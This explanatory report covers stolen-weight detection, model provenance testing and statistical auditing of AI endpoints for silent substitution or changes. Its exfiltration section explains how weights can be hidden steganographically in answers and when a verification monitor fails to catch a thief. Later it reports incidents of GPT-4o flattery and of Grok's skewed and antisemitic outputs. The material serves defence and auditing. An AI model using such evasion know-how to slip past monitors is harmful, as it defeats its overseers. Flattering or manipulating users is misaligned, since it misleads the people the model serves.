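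The size of the weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and a server that only sends text should have little reason to transmit so much. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If *S* is the size of the model, *B* the daily limit on outgoing data and *f* the share of that data the thief can use unnoticed, the theft takes *S* / (*B* × *f*) days. For the 1,000-gigabyte model:

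| Daily limit | Thief can use all of it | Thief can use 0.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GB | 2.4 hours | 20 days |
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 200 days |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 5.5 years |

A thief who first compresses the weights to 4 bits each halves all these times. The limit must also apply to all servers combined, because if each of 100 compromised servers has its own allowance, the thief can send a hundredth of the model through each.

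The provider cannot set the limit to zero, because customers have to receive their answers. A thief who controls the server can hide data in those answers, a technique called steganography. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The text reads normally, and an accomplice with a customer account collects the bits.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to detect a thief smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. The provider logs every request and answer with its random seed, and an isolated server recomputes a random sample using the same approach as Token-DiFR. With the seed fixed, an honest server could produce more than one token at only about 2 per cent of positions. If each of those positions allows two options, 1,000 tokens can carry at most 20 hidden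 bits, compared with about 16,000 if the thief could pick any token in the vocabulary.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the check limited the information that could escape to less than 0.5 per cent, the share used in the table. This is an upper limit for any hiding scheme that avoids detection, so a real theft would probably take longer. The false-positive rate is less clear because the abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the main text gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower.

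Even the lower rate would be too high if every flagged token set off an alarm. At 280 tokens per answer, 250 answers contain 70,000 tokens, and the check would wrongly flag about seven of them. Rinberg and colleagues let each provider decide how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first token in the most serious category. This rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest sequences of 250 answers and missed one kind of attack completely.

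Their own method combines weak evidence from many answers. The provider first measures how often an honest answer contains a mismatch, meaning a token that differs from the trusted recalculation by more than a chosen margin. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each new answer. Suppose at most 10 per cent of honest answers contain a mismatch. At the largest stake the method allows, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.5. For an honest server the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. If a thief's hidden data raises the share of answers with a mismatch to 50 per cent, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 answers.

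An honest server has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching a score of 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for errors in the initial measurement brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1 per cent. These limits hold only while the prompts and software resemble those used for that measurement.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open models. If the thief did not know the server's random seeds, the monitor detected the theft every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. A thief who knew the seeds could restrict the hidden data to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The monitor then always caught the thief on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but never within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. Honest recalculations on Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed by wide margins more often, which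 made the theft harder to detect. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the researchers built their 1,000 test sequences by resampling recorded answers, so the trials were not independent.

Leaking the 1,000-gigabyte model at 0.030 bits per token would take about 260 trillion tokens. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, at about 4 bytes per token, would need nearly three years to send that many. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers. Checking answers therefore protects weights much better than it protects small secrets.

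Checking answers works only if the thief can't bypass the log, take over the verification server or predict which answers it will check. It doesn't detect weights taken by other routes, such as in a stolen backup.

### Identifying a suspected copy

After a theft, the owner has to recognise the model when someone else has it. The thief may have fine-tuned it, quantised it or merged it with other models by averaging their weights. Any of these changes alters the hash, and even a light fine-tune breaks the ties that border inputs depend on. The owner therefore has to identify the model by traits that survive these changes.

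A model's owner can plant a fingerprint in it before release. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this by fine-tuning the model on a secret random string. The owner later sends the beginning of the string to a suspect model and checks whether it supplies the rest, which requires only ordinary queries. An unrelated model is extremely unlikely to complete a long random string, so false positives should be rare if the owner filed a dated hash of the secret in advance. Without that record, the owner could try thousands of strange prompts and present a lucky match as the fingerprint.

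Fingerprints are more likely to miss a copy, because a thief can block unusual prompts or train the planted response away. Tianshuo Cong and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of fingerprint survived several model-merging methods, while a watermark based on quantisation did not. A fingerprint also can't help if the model was stolen before the owner planted one.

An investigator who has both sets of weights can measure their similarity, but it is hard to know how much similarity to expect between unrelated models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues solve this with a test based on the numbering of a model's internal units. These units get random weights before training, so their order has no meaning. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special connection to unit 17 in another model trained from a different random start, while unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy usually still resembles the original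 unit 17.

The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units have the same position in their layers. With only 10 units per layer, the chance that every pair would match in unrelated models is about 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, so a perfect match by chance is far less likely. The *p*-values are exact, so the investigator can choose the false-positive rate.

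The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with *p*-values too small for the computer to represent. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. Mistral's chief executive had said in early 2024 that the leaked file was a quantised version of a model retrained from Llama 2, which suggests that the test can still work after a model is quantised.

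A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. A second version pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of internal values, and checks whether the pairings agree. A thief would normally have to shuffle both sets together to keep the model working. This version still recognised a model after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing blocks and retrained that block from scratch. It also worked on pruned models, from which a developer has removed some units or layers, and showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It has no exact false-positive rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread almost as evenly as true *p*-values would be.

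Neither version shows who copied whom, but a dated hash of the original weights helps establish which model came first. Two models can also be related because both developers legally started from the same open model. Both versions classify a distilled model as independent because it started from its own random weights.

Someone who stole a closed model is unlikely to publish its weights, so investigators often have only the suspect model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only these answers. It sends random prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the parent and each control give the same next token as the suspect. Suppose the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. The difference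 is about 4.5 standard errors, much too large to be chance. The test classifies the suspect as derived from the alleged parent only if the suspect agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control.

In two benchmarks with more than 600 models, between 90 and 95 per cent of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. In the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models found from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent. With more data, the test also detects similarities unrelated to copying.

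The choice of controls matters even more. When the researchers used only four controls, picked at random, fewer than 10 per cent of accusations in that benchmark were correct. A medical model, for example, needs to be compared with other medical models, because they tend to give similar answers even when none is a copy. Heavy fine-tuning can make the test miss a copy, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test it against developers trying to evade detection. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that compares token scores from the owner's model with the suspect's text, also assumes that the suspect does not filter or alter its replies to the test prompts.

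In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tune. They instead test for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its data, which unrelated models should not share. Models tend to memorize recent examples better than early ones, so the owner measures the probability the suspect model assigns to a sample of the training texts and checks whether the later ones score higher. If the owner shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on the same texts.

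The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero with 10,000 examples, and about ten with a million. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, including some made by averaging several fine-tuned versions, and got *p*-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so evading the test also made the model worse. The test also works if the suspect model returns only text, though the owner then has to estimate the probabilities from it.

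The owner can also test text from an unknown source, such as posts on social media. One version of the test needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to retrain part of the model several times on reshuffled data. In small-scale experiments, this version stopped working once the suspect had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of training data. Another version avoids retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

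An outside investigator can't repeat these tests unless the owner reveals at least part of the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order for a harmless subset of the training data, such as Wikipedia articles. A positive result does not strictly rule out distillation, because a model trained on the original's answers is not independent of the original's training run.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Accuracy | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | Merging |
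|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fingerprint | Queries and the secret | False positives should be rare | Can survive, but thief can train it away | Not established | Survived in a 2024 study |
| Simple weight similarity | Both sets of weights | No known error rate | Often survives, easy to disguise | Not established | Not established |
| Independence test | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs; chosen false-positive rate | Survives heavy training | Survived in one case | Can find shared layers |
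| Comparison of answers | Queries and suitable controls | 90–95% of accusations correct; 80–90% of copies found | Weaker after heavy training | Not established | Not established |
| Training order | Queries and the original's data order | *p* ≤ 10⁻⁸ for all but six of over 40 | Usually survives | Not established | Survives averaging of fine-tuned versions |

An investigator who can get the suspect's weights should use the independence test. If the investigator can only send queries, the training-order test gives stronger evidence than comparing answers. Comparing answers is better suited to choosing which models to examine more closely.

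### Two disputed models

Public accusations of copying have often relied on simple measures of similarity. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reports, on the news site TMTPost, that the group had found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention weights and a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), reported similar patterns in another part of the models. It called independent development extremely unlikely, partly because two models from the Qwen family differed from each other much more than Pangu Pro MoE differed from Qwen2.5-14B.

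Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. Code reuse could explain the copyright notice even if no weights were copied.

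The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. The paper's method summarises each layer by how widely its weights vary, which reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers. Unrelated models could have similar profiles because their designs and training methods are similar. One pair of differing Qwen models doesn't show how often unrelated models match. An independence test would be more informative, and anyone could run one because both companies have published their weights.

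A Korean case shows how a high similarity score can mislead. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, the head of an AI start-up, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found a similarity of 96.8 per cent in parts of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale values between layers. Upstage was competing at the time in a government programme to develop Korean models.

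LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and often stay close to it, so even unrelated sets can look alike. Suppose one model has the weights 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and another has 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0. Their cosine similarity, a common measure, is 0.98. Their correlation, which subtracts each model's average weight first, is −0.6, so weights that are high in one model tend to be low in the other.

Upstage denied the claim and held a public verification session. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, also rejected an accusation about altered licences. He said the company had used open-source code to help developers run the model, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution. The dispute ended within days, and a government minister thanked both sides. A developer's best defence in such disputes is a complete record of its training run, including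 versions of the model saved along the way, because such a record would be expensive to fake.

### Duties to report stolen weights

Developers' duties to report a theft of weights depend on where they operate and what happens afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Its definition of these lists harms such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but does not name theft of weights. Companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

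California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt therefore does not have to report it under this provision, though a warning would be most useful then.

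Separately, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure on national security or public safety grounds. The loss of a leading model's weights could well be material, but the company first decides whether it is.

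The European and Californian deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident, and the American investor rule allows further time to assess it. If a developer does not monitor outgoing data, someone could copy its weights without its knowledge, and the developer would not have to report the incident until the copy appeared elsewhere.

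## Choosing an alarm threshold: false positives and base rates

An auditor who tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, an endpoint that never changes sets off about 438 alarms. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities at commercial endpoints and found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Even if the hourly test caught all of these, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

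To limit false alarms to one per ten endpoint-years, the auditor needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 87,600, or about 0.00001 per test. With 189 endpoints, the number in that study, this would still produce about 19 false alarms a year.

Some tests can barely reach such a low rate. The permutation test for log probabilities shuffles 20 responses into two groups of 10. There are 184,756 ways to do this, and swapping the two groups gives the same result, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/184,756, or 0.000011. The auditor could raise an alarm only if the real split were the most extreme. Larger groups allow smaller *p*-values.

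A stricter threshold also lowers the chance of detecting a real change. Suppose the test statistic follows a bell curve and a change raises it by 3 standard deviations. A 5 per cent threshold lies 1.6 standard deviations above the no-change average and catches the change 91 per cent of the time. A threshold set for one false alarm in ten years lies 4.2 standard deviations above it and catches the change 11 per cent of the time. The auditor repeats the test every hour, so if the tests are independent, a lasting change still has a 94 per cent chance of being caught within a day. If a provider switches to a cheaper model for only three busy hours, the chance is 29 per cent.

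### Combining results over time

An auditor can require several alarms in a row instead of raising the threshold. If hourly tests were independent, four consecutive false alarms at the 5 per cent level would occur about once in 19 years. But the tests often aren't independent. The log probability study compared each 24-hour window with the one before, so successive tests shared 47 of their 48 readings, and one odd reading could affect many tests.

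The border-input study by Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only after at least four days below the threshold followed by at least four above it. Requiring the days below the threshold guards against a reference sample that is unrepresentative by chance, which would raise every later reading. However, the rule takes at least four days to confirm a change, and it could not confirm any that began in the first or last few days of the 23-day study.

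Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, add up small deviations. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI: the alarm sounds when a running statistic first passes a level chosen to control false alarms. In a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, the auditor expresses each reading as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the endpoint's normal average, and updates a total:

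*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*).

The alarm sounds when the running total *C* exceeds a level *h*. With *k* = 0.5, readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. No single reading is remarkable, but the total is climbing. A second total detects falls. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, the best *k* is half the shift the auditor wants to detect.

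According to SigmaXL, a statistics software company, a chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 raises a false alarm once every 465 readings on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings. The table compares this chart with a rule applied to each reading separately, assuming hourly readings that are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
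|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3.07 standard deviations | 19 days | 52 hours |
| CUSUM with *h* = 5 | 19 days | 10 hours |
| One reading beyond 4.39 standard deviations | 10 years | 119 days |
| CUSUM with *h* = 10.2 | 10 years | 21 hours |

Raising *h* from 5 to 10.2 makes false alarms almost 190 times rarer but only doubles the detection delay. CUSUM is therefore far better than a strict threshold on single readings for detecting a small, lasting change. Results on real endpoints will not match these figures exactly, because the readings are not fully independent or perfectly normally distributed. Chauvin and colleagues suggested CUSUM for tracking log probabilities but did not test it.

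*Who Drifted* (2026) tested several alarm rules on an AI judge, a model that grades other models' answers. A rolling test that did not correct for repeated checks raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the unchanged runs on one data set and 67 per cent on another. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, controlled false alarms but missed a subtle change. An "anytime-valid" test, which limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the auditor checks, raised false alarms in about 3 per cent of unchanged runs and detected 83 to 100 per cent of the changes. The monitor for stolen weights that multiplies a score after each answer works on the same principle.

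### Using the endpoint's own history

All these rules need an estimate of how much an unchanged endpoint varies, and the best source is often the endpoint's own record. The log probability study calculated its 12-standard-deviation threshold from each endpoint's last 100 test results, so noisier endpoints had higher thresholds. It also required a minimum absolute shift, because at a very steady endpoint even a trivial change could be 12 standard deviations from normal.

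Real systems produce extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts, which is a reason to set the threshold at 12 standard deviations rather than the 4.2 that would be enough under a bell curve. If the auditor assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, the only guarantee is that at most 1 result in 145 will be that far above the average, which would allow up to 60 false alarms a year. The field data give a much lower limit. Even if all 37 suspected changes were false alarms, the rate would be about one per 10,000 tests.

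A running average can hide a gradual change. If a provider alters its system a little each week, each new result may look normal compared with the previous hundred. The auditor should therefore also compare current answers with a fixed, older reference.

### Why honest endpoints differ

Averaging and stricter thresholds reduce errors due to chance, but not errors caused by an honest provider running the model differently from the auditor's reference copy.

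The software that runs a model can greatly affect its test scores. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models with five common inference programs and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware the same. One reasoning model scored 78.5 per cent on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with Ollama, the largest gap in the main experiment. Without Ollama, that model's scores on the same test varied by 4.9 points, and several other models' scores varied by less than half a point.

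Differences also appear between companies selling the same open model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked endpoints for random numbers and strings, since models have characteristic biases when generating such output. Their method distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. The method had a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent in a separate test, so chance is unlikely to explain so many differences.

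Providers may also add text to the prompt. *AgentProv* compared the prompt token counts that 75 endpoints reported with counts calculated from each model's official prompt format. The counts differed at 44 per cent of the endpoints. Nine endpoints consistently reported between 1 and 25 extra tokens, which suggests hidden instructions or a slightly different format.

The auditor's own conversation can cause a false alarm. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that models answer differently late in a long conversation. When the reference answers came from new conversations, a version of Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged all nine models tested as changed, in 55 to 100 per cent of repetitions. Tian's alternative sends the same conversation history to the developer's official endpoint at the same time and compares the replies. On two closed models, this method had a false-positive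 rate of 5.6 per cent and detected 81 per cent of substitutions after four turns.

In an earlier run, Tian collected the reference answers two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. A test with a true false-positive rate of 5 per cent would reject at least three of 24 about 12 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the delay caused the rejections. Collecting both sets of answers at the same time is still a sensible precaution.

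To accuse a provider of substitution, an auditor has to rule out a range of legitimate configurations, which together form a composite null hypothesis. The threshold has to be high enough that even the most suspicious-looking legitimate configuration rarely triggers an alarm, which can leave the test with little power to detect real substitutions.

### API-TAIL: allowing for many configurations

*API-TAIL*, a method published in October 2026, tries to distinguish a small shift in all of an endpoint's answers from a large shift in a few of them. A change in temperature or a default system prompt tends to cause the small, general shift. If a provider secretly sends 10 per cent of requests to another model, only a few answers look very odd.

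The auditor first gives each answer to a trusted copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each token is. A token's surprisal is minus its log probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. If *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprisal the model would expect at that position, and *v*ₜ is its variance, the answer's typicality score is

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ *v*ₜ).

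Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a 90 per cent probability and another 10 per cent. Their surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30. A typical answer contains the unlikely token three times and scores zero. An answer that contains it eight times has a total surprisal of 20.7, compared with an expected 9.8. The standard deviation is 3.6, so this answer scores about 3.

The second step is temperature alignment. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, every answer looks too surprising. The auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which they sum to almost zero. This removes most of any shift shared by the whole batch. A few answers from another model can move the fitted temperature only slightly. In one test, substituting 10 per cent of the answers moved it from 0.50 to 0.57.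 Without temperature alignment, the method lost all its power in three of the four test settings.

The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations per test setting, varying the temperature, the cutoffs for unlikely tokens, the penalties for repetition, the numerical precision and the system prompt. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that no more than 5 per cent of the audits exceeded. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold.

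The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B. They sent some requests with fixed settings and a limit of 30 tokens, and others with the provider's default settings and a limit of 400 tokens. The table shows the results for each model's main substitute, which was the previous Qwen release for Qwen3.8-27B and a cheaper Gemma model for Gemma-4-31B. Each substitute answered 10 per cent of requests.

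| Claimed model and answers | Alarm if count exceeds | Highest false-positive rate | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 3.5% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, default settings | 5 | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.3% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, default settings | 5 | 6.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The thresholds and false-positive rates in the table are for audits of 200 requests. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The 6.9 per cent figure comes from a single Gemma endpoint, and the average for the nine Gemma endpoints in that setting was 0.9 per cent.

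The test almost completely missed one substitute, the previous Qwen release run on its developer's own platform with default settings. It detected practically none of the simulated cases of 10 per cent substitution, even with 400 requests, and at most 7 per cent of those at 25 per cent substitution. With 200 requests, it had detected the same release from another provider 69 per cent of the time, so how a substitute is run can matter as much as which model it is. Collecting more answers does not help if hardly any of them are unusual for the claimed model.

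The false-positive rates depend on which endpoints count as honest. The researchers analysed ten other endpoints separately because they used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. With default settings, the test flagged some of this group's Gemma endpoints in more than a third of audits. A Qwen endpoint that openly documented its system prompt set off an alarm in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with default settings.

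The choice of configurations matters just as much. When the researchers left out the penalties, the false-positive rate for short answers from the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9 per cent. An auditor could keep adding configurations until no honest provider failed, but each addition can raise the threshold and make dishonest providers harder to detect. The researchers fixed their list before scoring any of the collected answers, so they could not choose the configurations that gave the best results.

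### AgentProv: comparing choices of tool

*AgentProv* avoids some of these problems by ignoring the wording of answers. It gives a model a task and several tools that do the same thing, such as three ways to send an email, and records which one the model chooses. The researchers ran each of 20 tasks 50 times and used a permutation test to compare how often the model chose each tool with how often a reference model did. Models have stable preferences between equivalent tools, and a system prompt about tone or customer service often doesn't change them.

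To measure false positives, the researchers added each of three system prompts to five small open models without changing the weights. The prompts were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer service instruction of about 50 tokens. *AgentProv* wrongly rejected the model in 1 of the 15 cases (7 per cent), Model Equality Testing in 10 (67 per cent), and the rank-based uniformity test in 8 (53 per cent).

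The difference is large, but 1 in 15 is an imprecise estimate. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 32 per cent. In a further test that used agent instructions telling the model how to call tools, *AgentProv* wrongly rejected two of six models. Evidently, a system prompt about tools can change the choices the method relies on.

The method also misses some real changes. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different open models, but it failed to flag one of two models after 4-bit quantisation and both after 8-bit quantisation. When a provider mixed a cheaper OpenAI model with the genuine one, *AgentProv* stopped raising alarms once the genuine model handled 40 or 50 per cent of requests, depending on the pair. It would therefore be a poor choice for detecting the 10 per cent substitution that *API-TAIL* targets. It is more useful for checking whether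 an endpoint mostly serves the right model behind an unknown system prompt.

The choice of test can determine whether a provider is accused. Of nine commercial endpoints, Model Equality Testing rejected eight, the rank-based test seven and *AgentProv* two, but nobody outside the companies knows how many were serving the wrong model.

### How many accusations are correct

A provider facing an accusation needs a different figure from the false-positive rate: the share of flagged endpoints that are actually dishonest. This is the test's positive predictive value, and it depends on the base rate, which is how common dishonesty is. If *b* is the base rate, *w* the power and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct accusations is

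*bw* / (*bw* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints secretly send 10 per cent of their requests to a cheaper model. For Gemma with default settings, the test has a power of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 6.9 per cent. At those rates it flags all 50, but also about 66 of the other 950, so only 43 per cent of its flags are correct. For Qwen with default settings, the power is 0.69 and the false-positive rate is 0.2 per cent. At those rates the test flags 34 or 35 of the 50 and about two of the others. It misses almost a third of the endpoints that use the cheaper model, but 95 per cent of its flags are correct.

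| Share of endpoints that are dishonest | Correct accusations: power 1.00, false positives 6.9% | Correct accusations: power 0.69, false positives 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 78% |
| 5% | 43% | 95% |
| 20% | 78% | 99% |
| 46% | 92% | Over 99% |

The 43 per cent figure is pessimistic because it assumes every honest endpoint behaves like the worst of the nine Gemma endpoints. At the nine endpoints' average false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent, 85 per cent of accusations would be correct. The calculation is optimistic in another way, because it assumes dishonest providers use a substitute the test can detect. If they all used one it missed, every accusation would be false.

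Nobody knows the true base rate. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 45.8 per cent of endpoints failed a check of the model's identity, but it covered only 24 endpoints, all run by unofficial resellers. Failing a check also doesn't prove dishonesty, as the system-prompt experiments show. The rate among large providers with a reputation to lose may be much lower, in which case the same test result would be weaker evidence against them.

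An auditor who tests many endpoints also has to correct for the number of tests. If none of 100 endpoints has an undisclosed change and each test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation is 99.4 per cent. Setting each test's false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent keeps this chance below 5 per cent.

A less strict option, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of accusations that are false. The auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share below 10 per cent among 100 endpoints, the auditor compares the smallest with 0.001, the second with 0.002, the third with 0.003 and so on, then flags every endpoint up to the last one whose *p*-value is at or below its threshold. If the four smallest values are 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0024 and 0.0062 and no later value meets its threshold, the auditor flags three endpoints.

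### When repeating a test doesn't help

The benefit of testing each flagged endpoint again depends on whether the errors in the two tests are independent. If they were, an honest endpoint with a 6.9 per cent chance of a false alarm on each test would have a 0.5 per cent chance of being flagged twice. In the example with 50 dishonest endpoints, the share of accusations that are correct would then rise from 43 to 92 per cent.

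Repeating a test may not make accusations more reliable, because the same honest endpoints may set off the alarm each time. Suppose the average false-positive rate is 6.9 per cent because 7 of every 100 honest endpoints use a system prompt that sets off the alarm 99 per cent of the time, while the other 93 never set it off. A second test would flag almost all of the same seven endpoints, so the share of correct accusations would stay at about 43 per cent, even though the auditor would have twice as much data and be more confident in the result.

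The published results look more like this second case. The Qwen endpoint with the documented system prompt failed 99 per cent of audits with default settings, so it would fail two audits in a row about 98.6 per cent of the time. In the *AgentProv* experiment, nine of the ten errors by Model Equality Testing came from three models, which failed with every system prompt, while another model passed every time.

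Repeating a test reduces errors from random sampling but not errors from a lasting difference in configuration. A second method helps only if that difference does not affect it too. In workplace drug testing, for example, mass spectrometry can clear a worker whose medicine triggers an immunoassay. If the provider declares the difference, such as a system prompt, the auditor can remove it by running the trusted copy with the same prompt, then set a new threshold for that endpoint without raising the threshold for other endpoints.

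## Scheduling tests and shortening the time to detection

A test can detect a change only if someone runs it while the change is in place. In April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ran for four days with an instruction that made it worse at coding. An auditor who tested on the first of every month would have missed it. How often to test depends on how long such changes last, which can be roughly estimated from ten documented changes at three companies.

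### How long changes went unnoticed

Times in the table are Pacific. The fourth column gives the date of the company's public explanation, which often came after the fix.

| Change | Started | First noticed | Explained | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: sources critical of Musk and Trump | Unknown | By 23 February 2025 | 23 February | Once users reported it |
| Grok: South Africa | 14 May 2025, 3.15 a.m. | 14 May, afternoon | 15 May | By the morning of 15 May |
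| Grok: antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | 8 July, morning | 11 July | 8 July, 3 p.m. |
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | 26–27 April | 29 April | 29 April |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August | 17 September | 4–18 September |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | Not reported separately | 17 September | 2 September |
| Claude: token selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not reported separately | 17 September | 4–12 September |
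| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | 4 March | 7 April |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not reported separately | 23 April | 10 April |
| Claude Code: word limits | 16 April 2026 | Not reported separately | 23 April | 20 April |

In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt, and VentureBeat credits a user known as Wyatt Walls with screenshots that revealed the line. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the edit on 23 February and said the company had reversed it once users reported it. eWeek reports that code reviewers had missed the edit. The detection lag is unknown because Babuschkin's explanation, as quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok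 blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), does not include the time of the edit.

The edit of 14 May was much easier to notice because it made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or television. Users noticed the same afternoon, and CNBC got similar answers from several accounts, according to NBC DFW. The answers stopped within hours. xAI explained them late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process.

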